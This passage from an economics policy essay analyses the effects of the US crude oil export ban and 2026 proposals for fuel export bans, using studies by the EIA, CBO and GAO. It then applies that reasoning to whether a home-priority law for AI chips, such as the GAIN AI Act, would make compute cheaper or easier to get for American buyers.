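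Then the government bans crude exports, and 3 million barrels a day have no buyer. Producers lower their price to find one. For each dollar of discount, refiners take another 0.25 million barrels a day, while producers shut the wells that cost most to run and so cut output by 0.05 million. Each dollar therefore removes 0.3 million barrels of the surplus, and the price has to fall by $10 to remove all of it:

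*7 + 0.25 × discount = 10 − 0.05 × discount*

The home price settles at $50, and refiners buy all of the 9.5 million barrels that the wells still produce.

Refiners save $10 on each of the 7 million barrels they were already buying, or $70 million a day. They gain an average of $5 on each of the extra 2.5 million barrels, because the first was worth almost $60 to them and the last only $50. That adds $12.5 million, so altogether they are $82.5 million a day better off.

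Producers lose $10 on each of the 9.5 million barrels they still sell, or $95 million a day. They also lose $2.5 million a day from no longer selling another half a million barrels, which earned between $0 and $10 each in profit, for a total loss of $97.5 million a day.

Producers therefore lose $15 million a day more than refiners gain. Most of the difference comes from home refiners putting 2.5 million barrels to uses worth less than the $60 a barrel that foreigners would have paid. The rest is the profit producers would have made on the half million barrels that stay in the ground.

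Producers can cut output more over several years, mainly by drilling fewer new wells. If they cut 0.25 million barrels for each dollar of discount, the surplus disappears once the price has fallen by $6.

| | Free exports | Soon after the ban | Some years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home price | $60 | $50 | $54 |
| Output, million barrels a day | 10 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| Home refiners' purchases, million barrels a day | 7 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
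| Refiners' gain per day | none | $82.5 million | $46.5 million |
| Producers' loss per day | none | $97.5 million | $55.5 million |
| Lost to everyone per day | none | $15 million | $9 million |

The ban still does harm in the last column, although the losses there are smaller. Producers lose less because they have moved their money into something else, and the country now produces 1.5 million barrels a day less than it would have with free exports. Refiners have also lost almost half of their gain. A government that judged the ban by its first few months would overestimate how much cheap oil it could deliver.

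### Crude had to stay, but gasoline could leave

Refiners have no reason to pass on any of the $10 discount if they can export gasoline. A refiner won't sell to a filling station in Ohio for less than a buyer in Mexico will pay. The option to export gasoline keeps its home price at the world price, just as the option to export crude kept home crude at $60 before the ban. The refiner buys crude at the lower home price, sells gasoline at the world price, and keeps the difference.

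The United States had this arrangement from 1981 until 2015. Shortly after the Biden administration floated a new ban and dropped the idea, the Dallas Fed's *A Ban on U.S. Crude Oil Exports Would Not Lower Gasoline Prices* (2022) predicted a "short-run bonanza" for refiners that specialise in light crude, which would end when low prices led producers to shut their wells. It also said that gasoline might become more expensive. When a large exporter withholds its crude, the world market has less oil and the world price of fuel rises, and American drivers pay that price.

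Governments have left the same gap in timber rules. Agerton and Upton, in *Decomposing Crude Price Differentials* (2019), point to restrictions on raw log exports that leave trade in wood products free. Economists have found that these rules lower log prices and with them the incentive to harvest. Supporters say the rules are meant to encourage investment in domestic processing, whereas American politicians usually defended the crude ban as a help to consumers.

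A rule on compute could have the same gap. AI chips are like crude, and the computing time or model answers that companies sell with them are like gasoline. The right of first refusal in the GAIN AI Act covered chip sales. A US cloud company that got chips sooner or cheaper could still have charged its customers the market price.

### Cheap crude in the Midwest

A pipeline shortage let economists check whether refiners keep the discount. Early in 2011, oil production in the Midwest and Canada outgrew the pipelines to the Gulf Coast, where crude could reach the world market. Crude piled up in the middle of the country. West Texas Intermediate (WTI), the main American benchmark, is priced at the storage hub in Cushing, Oklahoma, and it fell far below the price of internationally traded oil. Fuel still moved freely between the regions, so the Midwest was in much the same position as a country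 that bans crude exports but allows fuel exports.

Borenstein and Kellogg (2012) found in *The Incidence of an Oil Glut* that refiners passed on almost none of the drop in Midwestern crude prices to wholesale gasoline and diesel prices. If refiners had passed on their savings, Midwestern fuel would have become cheaper than fuel on the Gulf Coast, and it did not.

Borenstein and Kellogg argued that cheap crude didn't lower Midwestern gasoline prices because the region didn't make all its own fuel. The last gallons it needed came from the coast, so the local price had to cover the coastal price plus shipping. A refiner in Illinois with cheap crude could charge that same price, and it had no reason to charge less because it could already sell everything it made. They concluded that new pipelines to the Gulf, such as the southern part of Keystone XL, would raise the price of Midwestern crude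 without raising the price of Midwestern gasoline.

The evidence comes from a bottleneck rather than the export ban, and it covers wholesale prices. Neither limitation weakens the result much. Filling stations buy at wholesale prices, so a saving that never reached wholesalers is unlikely to have reached drivers. If the Midwest had produced more fuel than it needed, refiners would have had to ship the surplus out, and the local price could have fallen below the coastal price by about the cost of shipping. The coastal fuel price would still have determined the Midwestern price, whatever local crude cost.

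Since refiners kept the discount, they had reason to want it to last. ConocoPhillips owned refineries in the Midwest and a share of the Seaway pipeline, which carried crude north from the Texas coast to Cushing. Reversing the pipeline would have helped drain the glut at Cushing. A 2015 working paper by McRae, cited by Agerton and Upton, argues that the company held off in order to keep crude cheap. McRae estimates that the delay cost ConocoPhillips about $200,000 a day in pipeline profits and earned it about $2 million a day at its refineries. The company announced the sale of its share in November 2011, and the pipeline reversed direction the following May. Agerton and Upton note that ConocoPhillips was also selling many of its refineries at the time, so its motives are hard to infer from the dates alone.

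### How much of the discount came from the ban

Between 1984 and 2011, WTI usually traded within $2 to $4 of Brent, the international benchmark crude from the North Sea, and for most of that time WTI was more expensive, according to the Congressional Research Service. By September 2011, WTI was nearly $30 cheaper. Supporters of repeal often blamed the export ban for the gap, arguing, as Ebinger and Greenley did, that refineries suited to heavy crude would buy light shale oil only at a discount.

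Agerton and Upton tested this argument against a simpler explanation, that there were too few pipelines. They used monthly prices from 1990 to 2015 for six American crudes, three from inland areas and three from the Gulf Coast, close to refineries and deepwater ports. If refiners couldn't absorb more light oil, coastal crude should also have sold at a growing discount, because the ban kept it from leaving. If pipelines were the problem, the discount should have been mostly inland.

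US crude prices fell relative to Brent mostly inland. From January 2007 to April 2012, WTI at Cushing lost about $3.50 a year against Brent. Light Louisiana crude on the coast lost about 59 cents a year, and the other two coastal crudes showed no clear decline. After the Seaway pipeline reversed direction in May 2012, the inland crudes gained roughly $5 to $6 a year against Brent, even though the export ban was still fully in force.

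The two economists then estimated how closely the price gaps tracked a measure of each explanation. For pipelines, they used the share of crude that left the middle of the country by rail and barge, which cost more than pipelines and so become attractive only when the pipelines are full. That share peaked at 60 per cent, a level they associate with a discount of about $13 to $23 a barrel on inland crude. For refineries, they used the average density of the crude that Gulf Coast plants were processing, which could account for at most $2.72 a barrel.

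They conclude that pipelines explain half to three quarters of the inland price gap. That estimate is the share of the gap's movement that follows the use of rail and barges, so the rest isn't necessarily due to the ban. Their refinery measure accounted for less than 1 per cent of the movement in inland prices.

Agerton and Upton's method could still understate the effect of the ban. Average density is a crude measure of what hundreds of units in different refineries can handle. The pipeline shortage may also have hidden some of the ban's effect by keeping oil inland that would otherwise have reached the coast and lowered prices there. They acknowledge that they can't tell how refiners would have coped with those extra barrels. They also point out that pipeline capacity caught up within a few years, while the refinery problem was smaller but lasted longer.

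The gap opened again in mid-2018, more than two years after repeal, when WTI was about $10 a barrel below Brent. The Congressional Research Service attributed this largely to a lack of pipelines and port capacity. Exporters could legally ship as much as they liked but couldn't get enough oil to the coast.

### What forecasters expected from repeal

Before Congress voted in December 2015, at least eight teams predicted the effects of lifting the ban. Their predictions differed widely for crude prices and far less for gasoline prices.

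Medlock (2015), in *To Lift or Not to Lift?*, published by Rice University's Baker Institute, found that the ban was already holding down US crude prices. He used hedonic pricing, which estimates what buyers pay for each characteristic of a product, in this case the characteristics of crude that matter to refiners. He argued that American refiners had already stopped importing most light crude and were replacing heavier grades with shale oil. Since domestic refiners were the only buyers, high-quality shale oil had to compete on price with the poorer oil it was displacing. The resulting discount would grow as shale oil displaced still poorer grades, until someone built new refineries or Congress lifted the ban. At a world price of $50 a barrel, he estimated that the ban lowered US prices by up to $8 a barrel.

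Medlock also compared earlier forecasts by consultants and think tanks. ICF expected repeal to raise the price of WTI by an average of $2.25 to $4 a barrel, and NERA expected $2 to $9. The Aspen Institute and a manufacturers' foundation expected nearly $25 in 2016, shrinking to about $5 by 2025. Forecasts of extra production ranged from about 100,000 barrels a day (ICF) to 2.3 million (IHS). The gap between WTI and Brent had already shrunk to a little over $5 in the first quarter of 2015, so repeal couldn't have raised the US price by anything like the $25 in the Aspen forecast in early 2016.

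The Energy Information Administration's *Effects of Removing Restrictions on U.S. Crude Oil Exports* (2015) used the agency's own models to estimate for Congress what repealing the export ban would do. In its central case, with US production a little above 10 million barrels a day in 2025, repeal changed nothing. Refiners could use all the oil by continuing to cut imports, and WTI stayed about $6 a barrel below Brent with or without the ban, roughly the cost of shipping oil overseas.

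The EIA also modelled a case in which drillers found much more oil than expected. Production under the ban reached 13.6 million barrels a day in 2025, and WTI sold for $15 less than Brent because investors needed a discount that large to build new refining capacity at home. They also needed a quick return, since Congress could lift the ban and end their advantage. Repeal raised WTI by $5.87 a barrel, cut the gap to about $8 and added 470,000 barrels a day of output.

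In this case, most of the oil that the ban kept from being exported as crude would have been exported as refined products instead. Keeping the ban held crude exports down to 1.2 million barrels a day, compared with 3.64 million after repeal, but exports of gasoline, diesel and other products were 1.76 million barrels a day higher under the ban. Total petroleum exports were therefore only 0.69 million barrels a day lower, a difference of about 7 per cent.

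The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of legislation, analyzed repeal of the export ban in *H.R. 702 A bill to adapt to changing crude oil market conditions* (2015). It estimated that processing surplus light oil would cost refiners between less than $1 and about $7 a barrel, which they would recover by paying producers less. Averaged across CBO's scenarios, repeal would raise the price of light crude at the well by about $2.50 over ten years. The price of medium-grade oil would rise by half as much, and that of Californian heavy oil, which suited nearby refineries, would hardly change. Taxpayers would also gain a little, because the federal government collects a percentage of the value of oil from public land and waters. CBO expected repeal to bring in $1.4 billion over the decade.

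Repeal could raise the price of American crude and still lower the price of gasoline, because gasoline in the United States follows Brent. In the EIA's case with abundant oil, higher American production lowered Brent by 92 cents a barrel and gasoline by a cent a gallon. Economists writing for the think tank Resources for the Future expected gasoline to fall more, by 3 to 7 cents a gallon, according to the University of Wyoming's *Lifting crude oil ban means lower gasoline prices* (2015). They reasoned that free trade would send light crude to foreign refineries built for it and leave American refineries with the heavy crude that suited them, so the same crude would yield more gasoline worldwide. Their estimate also factored in OPEC's reaction, and they warned that the saving might take years to arrive.

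| Forecast of repeal | US crude price | US gasoline price |
|---|---|---|
| Medlock | Removes a discount of up to $8 a barrel when the world price is $50 | No increase |
| EIA, central case | No change | No change |
| EIA, abundant oil | Up $5.87 a barrel | Down 1 cent a gallon |
| CBO | Light crude up about $2.50 a barrel on average, and between nothing and $6 in any year | No estimate |
| Resources for the Future | Probably little change | Down 3 to 7 cents a gallon |

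Much of the disagreement about crude comes from different assumptions about how much light oil American refineries could absorb. Between 2011 and 2014, refiners had cut their imports of light crude by a million barrels a day and of medium crude by 800,000. The EIA assumed they could keep cutting imports. Some other studies assumed they had almost no imports left to replace, and so found larger discounts at lower levels of production.

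The other reason is production, which rose far above the EIA's central case. In December 2019 US wells were producing about 12.8 million barrels a day. The EIA had expected the gap under a ban to pass $10 once production reached about 11.7 million. Repeal encouraged some of the drilling, but the EIA estimated that effect at 3 to 4 per cent of output, too little to account for the difference. If Congress had kept the ban, it would probably have lowered the price of US crude by more in 2019 than it ever did before 2015.

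### What happened to prices after repeal

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) returned to the question in *Crude Oil Markets* (2020), which compared monthly prices in the five states that produce the most oil with Brent from January 2009 to March 2020. Its statistical method treated every month as a possible date for a lasting shift in the price gap, so GAO didn't have to assume that anything changed in December 2015. GAO also interviewed economists and people in the refining and shipping industries, though only 25 of the 66 it approached agreed to talk.

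In four of the five states, the price producers received rose by 4 to 9 per cent relative to Brent in the months after repeal. Brent averaged about $44 a barrel in 2016, so the increase was roughly $2 to $4. That is close to CBO's average of $2.50 and to the $2.72 that Agerton and Upton allow for the refinery mismatch. Three different methods give an effect of the ban on crude prices of a few dollars a barrel in the mid-2010s, about a tenth of the gap at its widest.

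Producers' gains from repeal came at refiners' expense. In four of the five states, the gap between the New York gasoline price and the wellhead crude price fell by 9 to 17 per cent in 2016. Refiners couldn't raise gasoline prices to cover the higher cost of crude, because foreign suppliers would have undercut them. This is also why drivers saved nothing under the ban and paid no more after repeal.

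Added pipeline capacity may have caused some of the price increase. GAO found that capacity in some regions grew faster than production between 2010 and 2016, which would have raised the price of inland crude even under the ban. When production in the Midwest and the Rocky Mountains outgrew the pipelines again after 2016, producers there lost some of their gains. GAO describes its findings as associated with repeal and doesn't claim that repeal caused the whole change.

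The ban had also benefited owners of American ships. The Jones Act requires companies to use American ships for cargo between US ports, and those ships cost more to run than foreign ones. Under the ban, crude from Texas was so cheap that East Coast refiners were willing to pay for American ships to carry it, so part of the money producers lost went to shipping. Shipowners ordered new tankers. In 2016, after the ban was repealed and most of the discount had gone, shipments of crude from the Gulf Coast to the East Coast fell by 57 per cent, and the East Coast's imports of foreign crude rose by 35 per cent. An industry representative told GAO that one of the two US shipyards that could still build such tankers ended up with a workforce 90 per cent below its peak.

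### The 2026 case for banning fuel exports too

The research on the crude ban can't show what would happen if a government also kept gasoline and diesel at home, because refiners could then no longer sell at the world price. This question arose in 2026, when the Iran war closed the Strait of Hormuz. By 2 June, the average American price was $4.29 a gallon for gasoline and $5.43 for diesel, up from $2.94 and $3.81 before the war (Seigle, *Banning Gasoline Exports Will Harm U.S. Energy Security*, 2026). Over the same period, US exports of crude and fuel rose from about 10 million barrels a day to nearly 14 million. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, proposed a ban on gasoline exports while prices were high.

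Vikas Dwivedi, an energy strategist at the bank Macquarie, told reporters that a temporary ban on exports of both crude and fuel would probably crash US oil and gasoline prices, according to CNN's *Trump has a 'nuclear option' to slash gas prices* (2026). He said he would have called the idea nonsense for his whole career until then. The usual objection is that American refineries need heavy foreign crude, but he thought they could manage without it for a while.

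Another invented example shows why it matters that his ban covers both crude and fuel. Suppose crude costs $90 a barrel, the fuel made from it sells for $115, and refining it costs $8. If the government bans only fuel exports, a surplus builds up and the price of fuel falls. Once the fuel from a barrel sells for less than $98, refiners lose money on every barrel and cut back. The ban can therefore keep the price down by at most $17 a barrel, about 40 cents a gallon. Producers still get $90 for their crude, because they can sell abroad whatever refiners don't want.

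If the government bans crude exports too, the price of crude also falls. With crude at $60 a barrel, refiners can keep running until fuel drops to $68, which is $47 a barrel (about $1.12 a gallon) below the starting price. Crude producers now bear most of the cost, and the lower fuel price lasts as long as they keep pumping at $60.

Critics of export bans mostly accept that prices would fall at first but question how long the relief would last. Robert Auers of the consultancy RBN Energy told CNN that a ban could bring prices "way down next week" but that a year later they might be no lower than before. Bob McNally, a former energy adviser to President George W. Bush, expected refiners to make less gasoline and prices to rise again. *US export controls scenario* (2026), from the market-data firm Kpler, similarly predicts temporary relief at home, a much wider gap between WTI and Brent prices,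 and shortages that would reach Latin America first.

Seigle, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, traced the effects of a ban on exporting gasoline alone. Nearly all US gasoline exports leave from the Gulf Coast, which has 55 per cent of the country's refining capacity. Gasoline would pile up there and the local price would fall sharply. The pipelines to other regions were already full and tankers were scarce, so most of the surplus couldn't reach drivers in New York or Chicago. Gulf refiners would soon be losing money, so they would process less crude and make more diesel, which Khanna's bill left free to export, and the price of gasoline would climb back.

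The government would find it hard to stop them. Seigle concluded that the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct companies to give certain orders priority, might allow officials to decide where gasoline goes. Forcing a private refinery to run at a loss would go much further than any president has taken the law, and courts might treat it as a seizure of property that requires compensation.

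A ban on exporting fuel of every kind would close the diesel loophole, but it would leave refiners with a surplus. The United States exports more than 3 million barrels of refined products a day, according to Cahill's *A US oil export ban could raise pump prices* (Atlantic Council, 2026). Once storage tanks were full, refineries would have to cut production by about that much unless Americans burned more fuel. *Why Restricting US Oil Exports Would Backfire* (2026), from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, adds that companies might store fuel from the start and wait for the government to change its mind. That would shrink even the early fall in prices. One of the centre's authors had campaigned for repeal of the crude export ban a decade earlier, so the source isn't neutral, but the point about storage holds for any ban that people expect to be short.

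Dwivedi didn't dispute the wider damage. He expected world fuel prices to go "crazy high" and thought a global recession possible, which would hurt Americans too. He disagreed with the other analysts mainly about timing. An eight-week ban might end before refiners and drillers had fully adjusted, but a year-long one would not. No US government has banned exports of both crude and fuel in the shale era, so both sides rely on reasoning and models. The price studies of the old crude ban support the critics on a crude-only ban but provide little evidence about Dwivedi's proposal.

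Fear of a ban can move prices even if the ban never comes, because traders who buy WTI for later delivery have to allow for the chance that it can't be exported. McNally's firm estimated a 35 per cent chance that fuel prices would spike and the administration would restrict exports in some form. If traders had shared that estimate and expected restrictions to cut the price of US crude by $20, they would have paid $7 less for a barrel due after a ban could take effect. WTI would then have fallen relative to Brent and recovered once the threat passed.

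Traders had reason to fear an export ban in March 2026, even though Energy Secretary Chris Wright said on 12 March that there was "no discussion" of one, according to Argus Media's *US oil sector warns against export restrictions* (2026). The week before, officials had also said they weren't considering a release from the government's emergency oil reserve, and on 11 March Trump ordered one of 172 million barrels. It would still be difficult to measure how much the fear of a ban cost American producers, because the war was also changing shipping costs and the value of oil produced outside the Gulf.

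The administration came closest to an export ban in September. Trump said he was "very seriously" considering a halt to diesel exports, and analysts warned that this could send gasoline prices sharply higher, according to CBS News' *Trump is eyeing an export ban on U.S. diesel* (2026). Refineries make both fuels from the same barrel, so if a ban made diesel unprofitable and refiners processed less crude, they would also make less gasoline. By 3 October, European countries had agreed to put more diesel on the market and Trump had dropped the idea. "No, we were never gonna do it," he told reporters, according to IANS's *Trump rules out US diesel export ban* (2026).

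## Would a home-priority law make compute cheaper or easier to get at home?

The crude export ban lowered the home price of oil because drillers had to charge less to find an American refiner for every barrel. AI chips come from a few sellers, mainly Nvidia, which set their own prices and make customers wait when orders exceed output. A home-priority law would move American buyers up the waiting list, so they could get chips sooner but still pay the same price.

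### A queue instead of a market price

Suppose chipmakers produce 100 chips a quarter and charge everyone the same price. American buyers order 90 and foreign buyers order 40, including 5 for countries of concern, mainly China, for a total of 130. If sellers fill the same share of every order, each buyer gets about 77 per cent of what it ordered, so American buyers get about 69 chips.

| Who comes first | American buyers | Friendly countries | Countries of concern |
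|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 69 | 27 | 4 |
| Americans ahead of countries of concern; friendly countries share the freed chips | 72 | 28 | 0 |
| Americans ahead of countries of concern; Americans get all the freed chips | 73 | 27 | 0 |
| Americans ahead of everyone | 90 | 9 | 1 |

Priority over countries of concern can give American buyers at most the 4 chips that those countries would have received. The House version of the GAIN AI Act and the January 2026 rule both give this kind of priority, so they belong in the middle rows, where American buyers get 4 to 6 per cent more chips. Priority over all foreign buyers would give them 30 per cent more, mostly chips that would otherwise have gone to friendly countries.

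None of these rules would make a seller cut its price, because at least 25 orders from the United States and friendly countries go unfilled in every row. Sellers would have reason to cut the price only if exports stopped completely, which would leave 100 chips for 90 American orders. Oil drillers in that position kept pumping and accepted lower prices, since no single driller could keep the price up by producing less.

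Nvidia can respond to a home-priority law by making fewer chips instead of cutting its price. Suppose a chip sells for $100 and costs $25 to make, which is roughly in line with the 74.8 per cent gross margin Nvidia reported for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. If the elasticity of American demand is 0.5, the company would have to cut its price by 22 per cent to sell 100 chips at home instead of 90. It would then earn about $5,300, compared with $6,750 if it made only 90 chips and kept the price at $100.

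It's less obvious why Nvidia doesn't raise its price enough to eliminate the queue. One likely reason is that its biggest customers include Google and Amazon, which design their own chips and could switch more of their work to them. Nvidia's revenue doubled in a year while its gross margin rose by only 1.4 percentage points. Over part of that year, the cost of renting one of its older chips rose by almost 40 per cent. Nvidia's costs were rising too, so it may have charged more without widening its margin, but much of the gain from the shortage seems to have gone to companies that already owned chips.

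Buyers given priority would still pay any increase in Nvidia's prices, as other buyers would. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that rising costs have led the company to revise its pricing for fiscal 2028, which begins in early 2027.

The example also treats orders as fixed, but buyers would change them. Buyers who expect to receive 77 per cent of their orders have a reason to ask for more than they need, and buyers with legal priority have a reason to claim chips before their competitors do. If American orders rose from 90 to 120, priority over everyone would send all 100 chips to American buyers and work as an export ban, even though the law still permitted exports.

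### Are American buyers short of chips?

Supporters of the GAIN AI Act began their case with the wait for chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who sponsored the November 2025 version with Jim Banks, said that American customers "shouldn't be forced to wait in line behind China's tech giants" (Smith, 2025, *Senate Bipartisan Bill Proposes US Access to Advanced AI Chips*).

In a letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) wrote that customers had booked Nvidia's Blackwell chips about 12 months ahead in late 2024, and that some analysts expected advanced packaging to remain a bottleneck through 2028. The group also quoted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who told investors in August 2025 that "everything's sold out", including the older H100 and H200 chips.

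Opponents denied that any shortage existed. In CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* (2025), the trade lawyer Thomas Howell called the bill a solution to a "nonexistent problem." He cited Nvidia's denial and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who said in July 2025 that there were more than enough chips for the next couple of years. After Huang's remark spread, Nvidia said it could supply chips but that cloud rentals were scarce.

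Rental prices suggest that each side was right at a different time. The research firm SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 companies that rent out or hire AI chips. Its index for a one-year contract on an H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, fell to a low of $1.70 per chip per hour in October 2025, the month the Senate passed its defence bill with the GAIN AI Act included. Cloud companies had spare chips and were competing for customers at that point, so the opponents' case was fairly strong.

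By March 2026 the same contract cost $2.35, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). When the firm asked providers for just 64 H100-generation chips, half had none left. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September, and some renters were subletting parts of their clusters. SemiAnalysis sells this data and arranges rentals, so it gains from interest in the market, but other trackers also found steep rises. An index for the B200, a Blackwell chip, rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 six weeks later, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026). Kratsios had forecast two comfortable years, but supply was short after about eight months.

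The shortage continued through the autumn. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that in October the richest AI companies were struggling to get enough computing power and bitter rivals were forming alliances over it. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts rental prices at the end of November at $2.95 an hour for an H100, $6.88 for an H200 and $9.52 for a B200. The price of the newer B300 fell by 5.7 per cent that week, possibly because traders expected more of them to arrive. These are "implied" prices from a different series, so they can't be used to extend SemiAnalysis's curve. Still, according to Tunguz, Bank of America expects demand for AI compute to exceed supply through 2029.

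Rental prices measure the scarcity of working compute, however, and a chip works only once it has a building, cooling and power. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) argued that electricity was the tighter limit. It quoted Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, who told investors that the company had for years been short of space or power and not of chips. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also named power, though he thought that the bottleneck might move to chips at some point. (Amazon and Microsoft are donors to Brookings, but these were public statements to investors.)

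If power is the limit, priority helps American buyers less than the table suggests. Suppose American data centres can power only 75 more chips this quarter. Priority over everyone would still entitle their owners to 90, but they could use only 75, which is 6 more than they'd have had without the law. The other 15 would sit in warehouses. By spring 2026 chips were certainly part of the problem, since SemiAnalysis reported tight supply of memory and of N3, one of TSMC's most advanced manufacturing processes. It also reported rising prices for data-centre space and gas turbines, so chips weren't the only thing limiting buyers.

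### Do exports take chips away from American buyers?

A shortage at home doesn't prove that exports cause it. Gregory Allen, who like Howell is affiliated with CSIS, argues that there have been many more willing customers than chips since 2022, so any chip Nvidia sold to China would have meant one fewer for a customer elsewhere, especially in the United States. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* contrasts his argument with that of Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, who thinks months of waiting may be normal for such complex products. Triolo also argues that heavy demand for cloud rentals is separate from Nvidia's capacity to supply new chips.

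Allen's argument holds for a single pool of identical chips, but the 2025 dispute was about the H20, a chip Nvidia made specially for China. Nvidia said that selling it had "no impact" on its supply of other products. Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund replied that the H20 has the same components and comes from the same factories as the chips for American customers, so Nvidia could have made more Blackwells instead. Americans for Responsible Innovation also listed memory, packaging and the boards under the chips as shared inputs.

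Whether Nvidia or its critics are right depends on which production stage is scarcest in a given quarter. An H20 can displace a Blackwell if that stage is packaging or memory, but not if it's a production line the H20 doesn't use. Nvidia's newest chips, the Rubin series, use a more advanced TSMC process than the H200, and that process was among the stages SemiAnalysis found tight in 2026. An H200 for a Chinese customer therefore takes no capacity from the lines that make Rubin processors, although both chips' memory comes from the same three manufacturers.

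The argument that exports crowd out American buyers is stronger for finished H200s than it was for the H20, because American customers want H200s. SemiAnalysis found them almost impossible to rent in March 2026, and their rental price rose by 14.7 per cent in the last full week of November. An H200 held in Hong Kong until Beijing approves it could be used in the United States if a buyer there had the electricity to run it.

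The quantities are small, though. Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter to October were $2.4 billion, or about 2 per cent of its $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue, so American buyers would have gained little even if they had received all of those chips. Nvidia has since stopped these shipments, and its forecast of $130 billion in revenue for the next quarter assumes no sales of data-centre compute to China, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). Priority over China alone would therefore free almost no chips now. The House bill would also have covered Chinese companies' purchases for data centres in other countries, which may add a little.

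China's share was larger when Congress began debating the idea. In 2024 Nvidia got 13 per cent of its revenue from China and 47 per cent from the United States, while AMD got 24 per cent from China and 34 per cent from the United States, according to the American Action Forum's *The GAIN AI Act in Context*. If Nvidia had sold China's share to American buyers, they would have received 28 per cent more. These figures cover all of the companies' products, including chips for video games. Nvidia also counted sales by billing location, and some chips billed to Singapore or Taiwan ended up in American data centres, so the American share was probably higher than 47 per cent. In that case, a priority law would add less.

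Most exported US chips go to friendly countries, and the texts differ on whether Americans should come before those buyers. The first Senate version's statement of policy put Americans ahead of all foreign buyers. Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025) read the bill as covering allies such as the United Kingdom, and as refusing licences for the most powerful chips whatever their destination. The cut-off was a performance score of 4,800, and the H100 scores 16,000. On that reading, the bill would have banned exports of nearly every leading chip, even if no American buyer wanted them.

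Americans for Responsible Innovation told senators a week later that the act placed no restrictions on allies. A declaration of policy doesn't by itself block a sale, so the group may have meant the clauses that would have bound exporters. But its president, Brad Carson, had also said that every advanced chip sold abroad is one that the United States can't use. That is an argument for priority over buyers in every country, while the November Senate bill, like the House one, applied its right of first refusal only to countries of concern. The large gain in the table's last row is for a law that Congress has not seriously pursued since.

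### Cloud companies in the refiners' place

Most American companies that need AI compute would not receive these chips directly. The American Action Forum points out that most advanced chips go to a few very large cloud companies, which rent capacity to smaller firms and universities. The cloud companies are in the same position as refiners under the crude export ban, who bought American crude at a discount and sold gasoline at the world price.

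One difference is that a cloud company would still pay Nvidia's usual price for its chips, but would get more of them or get them earlier. Its gain would be the difference between what the chips cost and what customers pay. An H100 in a data centre cost at least $50,000 to buy, set up and run, not counting electricity and cooling, according to Latent Space's *$2 H100s*, an article about an earlier slump in rental prices. By a rough calculation, that comes to $1.14 an hour if the chip works around the clock for five years. The owner had 56 cents an hour left for electricity, cooling and profit at the rental price of October 2025, and $1.21 at the price of March 2026. The chip's cost hadn't changed, so nearly all of the increase went to the owner.

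Customers would benefit if the extra chips lowered rental prices, but a priority law doesn't add to the world's supply of chips. In the example, priority over everyone moves 21 chips from foreign buyers to American ones. The foreign companies that lost those chips would still need compute, and many would rent it from American data centres. American cloud companies would have 21 more chips and about 21 more chips' worth of customers, so they'd have no reason to charge less. For the same reason, cheap crude in the Midwest didn't lower the price of gasoline there.

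Compute doesn't move completely freely between countries. Some customers have to keep their data in their own country, and others won't trust an American provider. They would drop out of the American rental market, which would leave some spare capacity and lower the price a little. A rule that stopped Chinese firms from renting abroad would also reduce demand, but it would lower rental prices in Japan as much as in the United States, so it wouldn't favour American customers.

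How much of any saving cloud companies pass on also depends on how badly they need customers. Before late 2025, SemiAnalysis says, specialist cloud firms competed on price because they feared having idle chips. By the spring of 2026, they could demand longer contracts and bigger deposits and choose the dates that suited them. A priority law makes a difference only when buyers are waiting for chips, and cloud companies then have the least reason to pass on savings. When chips are plentiful, customers get low prices with or without the law.

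The largest AI developers would probably take much of the capacity that a home-priority law freed. They dominate four- to five-year contracts, which can each cover 24,000 to 48,000 Blackwell chips. They have also been renewing their contracts on older chips, which smaller customers could otherwise have rented. A new cluster that reached an American cloud company sooner might therefore already be rented to a single customer for the next five years.

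### What start-ups and universities would get

Both Senate sponsors spoke of small businesses, and two clauses in the House bill could help them. The right of first refusal, read literally, covers any quantity, so a university could buy 50 chips on the terms of a 50,000-chip order, a much better deal than it could normally get. The 15-business-day limit would be a problem, though, because many universities need longer just to approve a purchase. The chips would also be whatever the exporter was about to send to China, which in 2025 meant the slowed-down H20.

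The backlog clause might help more. Because one unfilled American order could hold up exports to China, Nvidia would have had a reason to serve small American customers promptly. That incentive depends on Nvidia wanting to sell to China. As long as its forecasts assume no such sales, leaving a start-up's order unfilled puts none of its expected revenue at risk.

Small buyers may also be reluctant to use these rights. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Transformer that AI companies kept quiet about the bill because Nvidia "can move you to the back of the line." He was campaigning for the bill and gave no example of Nvidia doing this. But the leading AI developers published no formal position on a bill written partly to benefit them. A company that won't comment on a bill seems unlikely to file a complaint that blocks its supplier's export licence.

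Under the January rule, small buyers get less, because exporters don't have to announce their sales or offer the chips to anyone. A start-up with an order at Nvidia might get its chips on time because of the rule without knowing it. The first Senate text aimed to give home buyers priority over all foreign buyers. That would free many more chips, but the large cloud companies could claim them on the same terms as a start-up, and they have more money and data centres ready.

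None of these texts gives anyone a right to rent compute, which is how most start-ups get it. The American Action Forum argues that smaller firms struggle mainly because they can't afford to own chips, and that high costs and opaque prices keep them out even when chips are available. The group opposes the bill, but its point about ownership holds whatever one thinks of export controls. A rule aimed at these users would look more like Western Australia's gas reservation, requiring cloud companies to set aside a share of their computing hours for universities and small firms. The gas policy leaves the price to negotiation, so a compute version would also need a price rule if it was meant to make those hours cheap.

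### How anyone could tell that prices had fallen

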